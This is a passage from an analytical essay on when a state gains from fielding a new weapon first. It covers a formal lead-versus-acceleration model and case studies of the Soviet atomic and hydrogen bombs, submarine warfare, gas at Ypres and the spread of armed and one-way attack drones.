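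Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 while it alone has the weapon and 0.5 once both sides have it. War costs each side a tenth of what they are fighting over, and a benefit is worth 90 per cent as much if it comes a year later. Under Bas and Coe's condition, the leader attacks if its rival's yearly chance of getting the weapon is above about 11 per cent. Below that, the rival can keep the peace by making concessions until it gets the weapon. If the weapon changed the leader's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war, an attack would not be worthwhile however likely the weapon was to spread.

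Bas and Coe assume that a rival is at least as likely to get a weapon after the leader has it as before, because the rival can then copy it or spy. So a leader that fields a weapon may raise its rival's chances of getting one enough that the leader is tempted to attack. The rival can foresee this and therefore has good reason to hide its progress. War can also break out before either side has the weapon, if one of them expects to be much worse off once it arrives.

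Their clearest example is New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Maori tribes on the northern coast got muskets from European ships and raided southern tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost thirty years and by some estimates cut the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northerners struck because they knew their advantage would soon pass. The raids fit this explanation, but tribes that only wanted land and captives would have used the muskets in the same way.

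The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Bas and Coe suggest that Washington put off the decision because it expected to have several more years. They concede that their model cannot rule out the simpler explanation that American losses in a war would have been too great.

### Four disputed quantities

The first two positions differ most on the acceleration. With b = c = 1, a four-year lead and no readiness gap, a leader should field the weapon if this brings forward the rival's acquisition by three years, but not if it does so by five. Few governments could estimate the acceleration precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

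The value of the lead depends on what the government will do with it. Britain fought no war while it alone had the new battleship, and a government that expects the same should use a small b. If b is 0.2, a four-year lead is worth 0.8, and the leader should hold back even if fielding the weapon would speed up its rival by only one year. A lead can still be valuable in peacetime if rivals make concessions because of it or if crews learn from operating the weapon.

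The balance after the weapon spreads determines how much the leader loses for each year that fielding speeds up a rival's acquisition. If c falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader loses 3 instead of 6 to the slow rival in the first case, and fielding is worthwhile. It is easy to overestimate or underestimate c. Washington overrated the danger from Soviet missiles with several warheads, but the money it spent out of fear was a real loss. Bas and Coe's model allows the balance to change once both sides have the weapon. For example, a state with better conventional forces may lose some of that advantage once both have nuclear weapons.

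Finally, the leader may be able to use its lead to protect itself before the weapon spreads. This changes the calculation more than anything else, because good protection reduces the loss in every later year, so the result again depends on the distant year H. Suppose a leader with a four-year lead and an acceleration of six years uses its lead to build defences that halve its yearly loss after spread. Over twenty years, fielding then comes to −4, against −10 for a leader that holds back and does not prepare. A leader that holds back could also prepare, with ten years to do it instead of four, but it would be designing defences against a weapon that nobody had yet used in service.

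## How soon rivals catch up: the atomic and hydrogen bombs

For most weapons, nobody can say how much sooner a rival got them because the leader went first. The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs are the best cases for an estimate, because Russian archives began to open around the end of the Cold War and historians can now compare papers from both sides. The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. That lead is easy to measure, but it is harder to work out how much the American bomb sped up the Soviet one and what the United States gained from being ahead.

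### American forecasts

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime science, warned Stimson that a free country could not keep the secret for long, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. They thought that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years, which was also the Franck committee's lower estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic project, expected a much longer lead. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collects Groves's forecasts and several others.

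| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

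Everyone in the table guessed too late a date, and people with more access to secrets tended to be further off. Groves knew, as most of the physicists did not, that a trust he had set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy slowed the Soviets most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's ability to strip factories from Eastern Europe, search Central Asia for ore and take resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest.

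Forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were also still saying it in 1947 and 1949. They seldom made clear whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomber that could reach America. American intelligence had no agents in the Soviet Union who might have corrected them. The armed services' forecasts matched their interests. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later.

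### What sped up the Soviet bomb

Stalin learned about the bomb years before he seriously tried to build one. One early source was John Cairncross, secretary to the British minister who chaired the committee overseeing Britain's atomic work, according to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum. But the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that put a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, reports that in 1946 the government set a target date, which it missed by twenty months.

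Britain's experience suggests that how soon a country built the bomb depended more on the priority it gave the work than on what it already knew. British scientists had worked inside the American project during the war, yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union.

Stolen information saved the Soviets time. Their first bomb was a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, wrote that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's estimate that it saved months or even years. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, describes about 10,000 pages of reports in the secret police's safes. Kurchatov used them to check his team's results and looked for false information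 that the Americans might have planted, so his scientists still repeated much of the work.

The supply of plutonium also limited how much time espionage could save. Holloway reports that the Soviet Union did not have enough for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, two months after its first test, or for a third until 28 December. If the design had been the main difficulty, plutonium would have piled up while the designers finished. Instead, the designers seem to have waited for plutonium, so stolen information about reactors and plutonium production probably affected the date of the test more than stolen bomb designs did.

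The Americans also published a good deal themselves. On 12 August 1945, three days after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves released a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which included the basic science (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). It is hard to estimate how much time this report alone saved the Soviets, because their spies had already supplied much of what a bomb-builder would want to know. But Beria's officials kept the stolen papers from most Soviet scientists, and the published report may have helped those who never saw them.

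Only some of this time counts as acceleration in the sense of the worked calculation. Spies were reporting on the American work before anyone had tested a bomb, so they would have helped Stalin even if the United States had built its first bombs and not fielded them. Hiroshima led him to give the programme priority. If he would have done so anyway within a year or two of the war's end, the bombing brought the Soviet bomb forward by about that long. For the acceleration to exceed the four-year lead, Stalin would have had to wait until after August 1949 to give the programme priority, which is hard to believe when he already had the American designs. By the rule that compares lead with acceleration, the United States was right to go first if a year of monopoly did about as much good as a year of facing a Soviet bomb did harm.

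### What the monopoly bought

For most of those four years the United States had very few bombs. Paul Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, gives the stockpile as 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. These aircraft belonged to a unit in New Mexico and needed foreign airfields to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit the target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, nearly two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

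In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan approved that December assumed that the Western allies could not hold Western Europe. They would keep Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. These assessments support the simpler of the two explanations that Bas and Coe considered for why the United States fought no preventive war, which is that it had no quick way to win. It may also have expected several more years of monopoly.

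The Berlin blockade is the main test of how useful the bomb was in a crisis. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended in May 1949, after the Americans and their allies had kept the city supplied by air. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, conclude that atomic weapons "played no obvious role", since they neither deterred Stalin from starting the crisis nor made him end it. They think the crisis stopped short of war mainly because neither leader wanted another war so soon. Ward Wilson, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2013), similarly argues that a threat that takes eleven months to work looks like a failure.

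Avey thinks the monopoly explains why Stalin kept the blockade limited. Soviet forces in Germany were far stronger than the Western ones, yet they made few preparations for a wider war, and Moscow accepted defeat when the airlift succeeded. He also points to earlier Soviet retreats. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet command forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. In 1946 Soviet troops left Iran, and Moscow dropped its demands for control of the Turkish Straits. But Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American atomic attack in their decisions about Berlin. Stalin also had other reasons to be careful, since his country had just lost millions of people.

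Holloway finds that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would invite more pressure. American negotiators expected the Soviets to be more flexible at the London foreign ministers' meeting of September 1945, but found them more stubborn. The monopoly also made the Americans more confident, and so more willing to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which was perhaps its greatest benefit to them.

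Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best when the state making them can seize what it wants or carry them out with few bad consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither. They accept that the weapons are useful for self-defence.

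In a review of the book that grew out of this research, Kyle Beardsley objects that states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues 2020, *Roundtable XI-15*). Ambitious states, or those that have done badly in disputes, may be more likely to build them, which would hide any benefit from having them. States that feel stronger may also demand more and so fail as often as before. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, notes that the book rests on only 19 overt nuclear threats.

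Other scholars see a real benefit. *Tempting Fate*, the book in which Avey's chapter appears, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who each found that nuclear superiority helped the United States in crises early in the Cold War. Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* describes how American officials worried after 1949 about when their advantage would run out, and how some wanted a showdown before then. Much of this evidence comes from the 1950s, when the United States had hundreds and then thousands of bombs, so it is less informative about 1946, when the country had nine.

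The monopoly also left the United States unprepared for a Soviet bomb. Officials had relied on atomic weapons, rather than large forces of their own, to counter the armies that the Soviet Union could raise. In April 1950 NSC-68, a study that Truman ordered after the Soviet test, warned that the Soviet Union could launch a surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up of every kind of force. The defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, although the Korean War was the immediate reason. A more accurate forecast of the Soviet bomb would have let the government spread the cost over more years.

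If each year of monopoly helped the United States half as much as each year of facing a Soviet bomb harmed it, the four-year lead justified fielding the bomb only if doing so brought the Soviet bomb forward by at most two years. That limit is uncomfortably close to a reasonable guess at the actual acceleration. This calculation leaves out the war with Japan, and ending that war was Truman's main reason for using the bomb.

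### The hydrogen bomb decision

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in forms of hydrogen, and its designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding fuel. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war without finding a design that worked. After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller and several allies in government called for a crash programme. They argued that the Soviets would get such a bomb sooner or later, and that a United States without one would be a second-class power at best.

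The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and gave an energetic programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member supported such a programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The bomb would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and the committee saw no use for it except killing civilians on a vast scale. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it. The members still recommended producing more bomb material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing research on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic explosion more efficient.

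Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They were not sure that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and they did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. If the Soviets did use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

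The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test with instruments, even without inspectors, and that no country could be confident of its bomb without a test. For the same reason, a ban on MIRVs would have been easy to check twenty years later.

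An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that no American or Soviet representative ever asked the other side whether there was an alternative to building hydrogen bombs. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days earlier, too late to affect that decision. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the case did influence Truman's second order, six weeks later, for an all-out programme.

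In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design that worked, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. The first Soviet device instead had layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core, all squeezed by ordinary explosives. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, describe both programmes.

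| Date | Country | Size in megatons | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 | "Mike", the first two-stage device, weighing about 80 tons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 | The layered bomb, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 | "Bravo", a two-stage design suited to aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | The first Soviet two-stage bomb |

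The American lead in hydrogen bombs was three years if measured from the Mike test to the Soviet two-stage bomb, and about 21 months if measured from the Bravo test. But if the layered bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviets arguably had a usable one first. American experts usually refuse to count it because about 80 per cent of its energy came from fission, although the proportion was much the same for Mike.

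### Whether waiting would have been safe

The physicist Herbert York argued in his book *The Advisors* and in an article, York (1975), *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that Truman could safely have taken the committee's advice. York imagines that the United States gives up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but improves its atomic bombs, while the Soviets still test their layered bomb in August 1953, as they really did. That test would not have put them ahead, because in November 1952 the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton, slightly more powerful than the Soviet device. York thinks it could have done so even earlier without the work on Mike.

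The Soviet test would then have set off an American crash programme. If that had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have held its Mike test in April 1956. York expected it to go faster, because by 1953 the Americans would have had better computers and the results of the boosted-bomb tests, so he put the date between September 1955 and April 1956. In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviets would still have tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The United States would then have been at most five months behind, and it would have had more factories for the years of work needed to turn a prototype into a stockpile.

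York thought it more probable that, without Mike, the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. Mike had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have given them clues to it. He reasoned that they would otherwise have been slower to look for it, the Americans would have kept a lead of a year or more, and the whole contest would have started about three years later. He also saw a small chance that the delay would last until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power and more willing to make a deal.

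### Evidence from the Soviet side

The dates of Soviet decisions help to show whether the Americans sped up a rival that was coming anyway. Soviet leaders ordered work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman did, which weakens York's case for delay. German Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, which draws largely on closed presidential papers, dates the first theoretical work to June 1946, by a small team under the physicist Yakov Zel'dovich. In March 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed account of Teller's early design, and on 10 June the government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Andrei Sakharov thought of the layered design that autumn.

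A conference in June 1949 recommended further steps, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) records that a government committee was discussing how to speed up the work within four days of the announcement, and that on 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered the laboratories to design and build two kinds of hydrogen bomb. Truman's decision therefore seems to have changed the pace of a programme that already existed. The Soviet designs were independent, but Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* adds that American research had prompted the Soviet interest in the first place, and that the Mike and Bravo tests also made the Soviet effort more urgent.

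Designs can show whether a rival copied. The first Soviet atomic bomb was plainly a copy, but the layered bomb was Sakharov's own idea. Holloway reports that Soviet scientists learned nothing of interest from Mike, though York thought its fallout might have held clues. The earliest known Soviet paper on a two-stage bomb dates from January 1954, some weeks before Bravo. Wellerstein and Geist found that even after the Soviets had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. They also point out that the security services would have had every reason to claim the credit, since Sakharov later became a dissident. The stolen information may even have slowed the Soviets, who spent years on the unworkable design that Fuchs had described and gave it up only in early 1954.

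By mid-1954 the Soviets knew that a layered bomb small enough for their aircraft could not get much beyond a megaton without tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen. That limit would have pushed them to look for another method whatever the Americans had done, so York's date of 1957 or 1958 is probably too late. The most useful evidence would be a Soviet schedule from before January 1950 with a target date for a hydrogen bomb, which could be compared with what happened. The orders of June 1948 set a deadline only for studying the theory.

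The most likely acceleration is therefore shorter than York's two or three years, which brings the real history closer to his worst plausible world. York argued that waiting would have been safe even in that world, but his argument assumes that the Americans would have found the two-stage design in time. Teller and Ulam found it while finishing the calculations for a 1951 test that the government had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb, and without that test they might have found it later. The Americans would also have had no warning, since they knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen programme before August 1953. Four days before the layered bomb exploded, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon it would not have had by then in York's alternative history.

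## Who gains more once both sides have it: submarines and drones

Even if a leading state knew exactly when its rivals would catch up, it would still have to work out whether it would be better or worse off afterwards. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a way to make a rough guess in advance. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends mainly on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise itself. He calls a state's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity.

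Costly weapons that fit existing organisations favour the rich states that already lead. Horowitz gives the example of nuclear weapons, which widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The gap narrowed as the cost fell, because a state can build a nuclear programme gradually and even a crude bomb is very powerful. Cheap weapons take away the leader's financial advantage. When a weapon requires a new kind of organisation, the leader's experience can become a handicap, because officers who have succeeded with the old methods have reasons to keep them. Suicide bombing costs little but kills trained members, so a group has to change how it recruits and plans. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long records of success with other methods, never adopted it, but al-Qaeda did.

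Aircraft carriers are both expensive and hard to organise around, so few navies have tried to match America's, and most prefer to threaten them with submarines and missiles. A leader's existing weapons also affect how much it gains from a new one. Battleships were expensive and familiar, which should have helped Britain, but Horowitz thinks the dreadnought helped Germany narrow the gap because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

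Critics have attacked the evidence for the theory more than its logic. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object to Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups. He used a group's age to measure its resistance to change, and calculated age as 2006 minus the founding year. A group founded in 1983 that lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and may have formed in order to use it. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how well armed each group's enemy was, the effect of organisation was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine tests.

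Their most useful objection is that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt the method as unable to, though some may not have wanted it. The same problem applies to states, since many that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead. A leader that assumes an uninterested rival is incapable will be surprised if the rival changes its mind.

### Submarines against Britain

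By 1914 the Royal Navy, which had refused to build submarines until 1900, had more of them than any other navy. Uhlig (2004), in *The Submarine, 1776–1918*, counts 73 British boats, 55 French, 30 American, 28 German and 22 Russian. The British boats performed well, and some entered the Baltic, where no other British warship could go. But British cruisers soon ended Germany's overseas trade, which left British submarines few merchant ships to sink. German submarines, or U-boats, had thousands of targets because Britain depended on imported food and raw materials.

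Germany took two years to decide on an all-out campaign, mainly because sinking passenger ships angered the United States. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for five months would force Britain to make peace. From February 1917 U-boats attacked ships of any nationality without warning. The usual British figures for merchant ships lost to enemy action that year, mostly to U-boats, are as follows, in thousands of tons:

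| Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 590 | 880 | 600 | 690 | 560 | 510 | 350 | 460 | 290 | 400 |

Losses averaged about 660,000 tons a month over the first five months, so Holtzendorff got the sinkings he had asked for. At the worst point, according to Uhlig, one in four merchant ships that left a British port did not come back, and British and German officials both expected Germany to win. Britain held out partly because its government rationed food, made ports and railways more efficient, and pushed the Admiralty to repair the damaged merchant ships it had neglected in favour of warships. Holtzendorff had not allowed for these measures.

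The Royal Navy had been sending small warships to hunt for U-boats, but their crews could search only by sight. In May 1917 it began to gather merchant ships into escorted convoys. A convoy is not much easier to find than a single ship, so most U-boats now saw nothing. Karl Dönitz, a U-boat officer who later commanded the German navy, remembered that "the oceans at once became bare and empty". Over about two weeks in May 1918, eight U-boats waited off south-western Britain while 36 convoys passed. They found five of the convoys and sank three ships from them, along with two ships sailing alone. The escorts did not sink any of the U-boats. A year earlier, the same number of U-boats would probably have sunk a hundred ships or more.

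Earl St Vincent had warned Pitt that Fulton's way of fighting could cost Britain its command of the sea, and History Today calls this "a prophecy that nearly came true in 1917". About 350 U-boats, with never many more than 13,000 men, sank some 5,000 ships during the war, more than any submarine campaign since. Britain's own submarines could do nothing about it, however many there were, as Goschen had told the Commons in 1900. The submarine was the weapon that suited Germany best, but Germany could not use it fully without bringing the United States into the war. Uhlig thinks the Allies would probably not have won if the United States had stayed out.

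### Submarines in stronger hands

In the Second World War Germany tried again with more than a thousand U-boats and lost over 700 of them. The Allies had escorts from the start and later gained radar, long-range aircraft, broken German codes and American shipyards that could build merchant ships faster than U-boats sank them.

In the Pacific, the stronger navy used submarines to cut the weaker side's supplies. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, although Germany's use of it had been one of the main American reasons for going to war in 1917. The campaign began badly because American torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix them until the autumn of 1943. By 1945 American submarines had sunk over 1,100 merchant ships, which made up more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost,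 and very little oil was reaching the country. The submarine force had less than 2 per cent of the navy's personnel, and it lost 52 boats and about 3,500 men.

Japan was also an island that depended on imports, and it organised convoys late and defended them poorly. It had good submarines, but it used them mainly against warships, and American supply lines had enough ships and escorts to absorb losses. Submarines do the most harm to countries that depend on the sea and defend their shipping badly, as Britain did in 1917 with the world's strongest navy and Japan did in 1944 with a weaker one.

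Submarines also became expensive. A new American attack submarine costs more than four billion dollars, several hundred times what the US Navy paid for the *Holland* in 1900, after adjusting for inflation. Most of the difference pays for a nuclear reactor, which lets the boat stay underwater for months, and for the engineering that keeps it quiet. Only the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India operate nuclear-powered submarines. The American fleet is the largest, with more than sixty. In Horowitz's terms, the submarine went from a weapon that favours newcomers to one that favours rich states.

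Both sides had submarines in the Falklands War of 1982. After the British nuclear submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, Argentina's main surface ships stayed near their own coast for the rest of the war. Argentina had one modern submarine at sea, the diesel-powered *San Luis*. Its torpedoes failed, but the British spent a lot of effort and ammunition hunting it. Smaller navies can use cheap submarines to make their own waters dangerous, but not to cut off a great power's trade.

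St Vincent was therefore right about the first generation of effective submarines but not about later ones. The reversal did not help Britain much, because the war that nearly ruined it came first. The worked calculation holds the leader's yearly loss constant after rivals acquire the weapon, but for submarines that loss was very large around 1917 and had probably become a gain for the leading navy by the 1940s. A government that expects such a change should give most weight to the years in which it is likely to fight.

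### Gas and the wind at Ypres

Geography can decide who gains from a weapon that both sides have. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and broke several miles of the Allied line, but they had too few reserves to go much further. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the German Sixth Army further south, had objected beforehand. He wrote in his war diary that if gas worked the enemy would certainly use it too, and that the prevailing wind would let them do so about ten times as often. The wind there usually blows from the west, towards the German lines. Some of the chlorine that Britain used at Loos that September drifted back on British troops, but the British kept using gas clouds until 1918, while the Germans made their last gas cloud attack on them in August 1916. Rupprecht was right about the clouds, but both armies then turned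 to gas shells, which depend much less on the wind. Germany's stronger chemical industry helped it make these, and it was firing mustard gas in July 1917, more than a year before the British could.

### Armed drones

The United States fitted its Predator drone with missiles in 2001 and first used it to attack targets in Afghanistan that October. A Predator could circle for most of a day while its crew flew it by satellite link from another continent. Over the next decade American drones killed suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries with which the United States was not at war. On 30 April 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, admitted in a speech that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He added that not all of them would share American interests or take as much care over civilian lives.

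Scholars disagreed about how far armed drones would spread. In 2016 Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that many states would get them, but that they would matter little in wars between well-equipped states, whose air defences could easily shoot them down. The three expected larger effects where one side had no air defences, as in campaigns against insurgents, and where dictators wanted to watch and control their own people. Andrea and Mauro Gilli used Horowitz's own theory to argue that drones would spread slowly, because a state needs satellite links, trained crews, analysts and an advanced industry to get much out of them.

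Gilli and Gilli did not give enough weight to exporters. The United States refused most requests for armed drones, partly because of a 1987 agreement to limit exports of missiles and large drones. China sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria, among others. By 2016 Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria had used armed drones in combat. Turkey has since sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries, often with training and ground stations. In 2020 Azerbaijan used TB2s, with one-way drones from Israel, to destroy much of Armenia's armour.

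But buying drones is easier than using them well. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, a few years after buying them. Ukraine's TB2s did well in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia organised its air defences, as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann would have expected.

The effect of the American precedent is hard to judge. Nigeria and Iraq used their drones against insurgents at home, whom they were already bombing from aircraft, so they hardly needed an American example. Turkey's strikes on Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria look more like the American ones, although Turkish aircraft had been crossing the Iraqi border for years.

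For the United States, fielding the armed Predator first looks like a good decision. It had the weapon about fourteen years before any country other than its close allies, and used it throughout that time. Its fighters and missiles can also shoot down similar drones, so it has lost little each year since they spread. But a leader that counts only its own gains and losses leaves out the people harmed most, those in Libya, Yemen, Ethiopia and elsewhere whose governments or neighbours bought Chinese and Turkish drones.

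### The Shahed and its copies

The drones that now worry American commanders are one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, point out that these are closer to cheap cruise missiles than to Predator-type aircraft, which cost millions and fly home. The best-known one-way attack drone is Iran's Shahed-136, a small propeller aircraft with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres.

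*From Shahed to Geran*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, traces the design's spread. Houthi rebels in Yemen first used drones of this class against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Russia received its first shipment in August 2022 and was using them in Ukraine within a month. About two months later it agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to produce them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan that had lost its Western investors. A second factory in Izhevsk followed in 2023. Russia calls its version the Geran.

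The Russian factories kept changing the drone. The first versions followed a programmed route by satellite navigation, so Ukraine jammed the signals. Russia responded with antennas that can ignore jamming from several directions, and increased the number of receiving elements from four to sixteen in about two years. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, probably to report its position before it was shot down. By 2025 modems were standard, and by early 2026 the drones were passing signals to one another so that an operator in Russia could steer them by live video.

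The United States copied the Shahed too. The Arizona company SpektreWorks took apart recovered Iranian drones, and the first aim was to build a practice target for American troops, according to Sandboxx's *The LUCAS drone is a needed addition to America's arsenal*. The attack version, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), took eighteen months to get through the Pentagon's buying process. The first squadron deployed to the Middle East in December 2025 (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). LUCAS first saw combat on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

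The United States was a slow follower here. More than six years passed between the Houthi attacks of 2019 and the first American squadron, although buying the drone took only a quarter of that time. In March 2026, after LUCAS had flown in combat, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported a plan for mass production. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, written after the ceasefire, found that large-scale production had still not begun. By November the Pentagon had sent its Middle East command more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems, though that total covers many types. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on cheap precision weapons of this sort. It could easily afford them, so the delay fits Horowitz's argument that organisation can hold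 back a leading state that has the money.

### What an attack costs each side

Estimates of the Shahed's price vary widely. *From 300K to 70K*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, cites leaked documents in which Russia first paid Iran more than $370,000 per drone, or $193,000 each in an order of 6,000. It reports that local production has cut the price to about $70,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses a figure of $35,000 and finds that fewer than one in ten drones hits its target. On those figures, Russia spends at least $350,000 per hit, which is still less than the price of a typical cruise missile.

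A Pentagon fact sheet quoted by the aviation news site FlightGlobal gives LUCAS a range of about 800 kilometres, less than half that of the Shahed. The cheapest defence is a small drone that rams the attacker or explodes beside it. The website Broad Horizon says such interceptors destroy over 70 per cent of the Shaheds that Ukraine brings down. The price it gives for them is the least certain figure here.

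| Weapon | Cost each, in dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed, made in Russia | 35,000 to 70,000 | CSIS; UNITED24 Media |
| LUCAS | 10,000 to 55,000 | FlightGlobal |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | 1,000 to 2,500 | Broad Horizon |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | 125,000 | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Patriot interceptor missile | about 4 million | Horowitz and Kahn |

A defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends over a hundred times what the attacker spent, while one who uses an interceptor drone may spend less than a tenth of the attacker's cost. The difference comes mostly from how well the defender has adapted.

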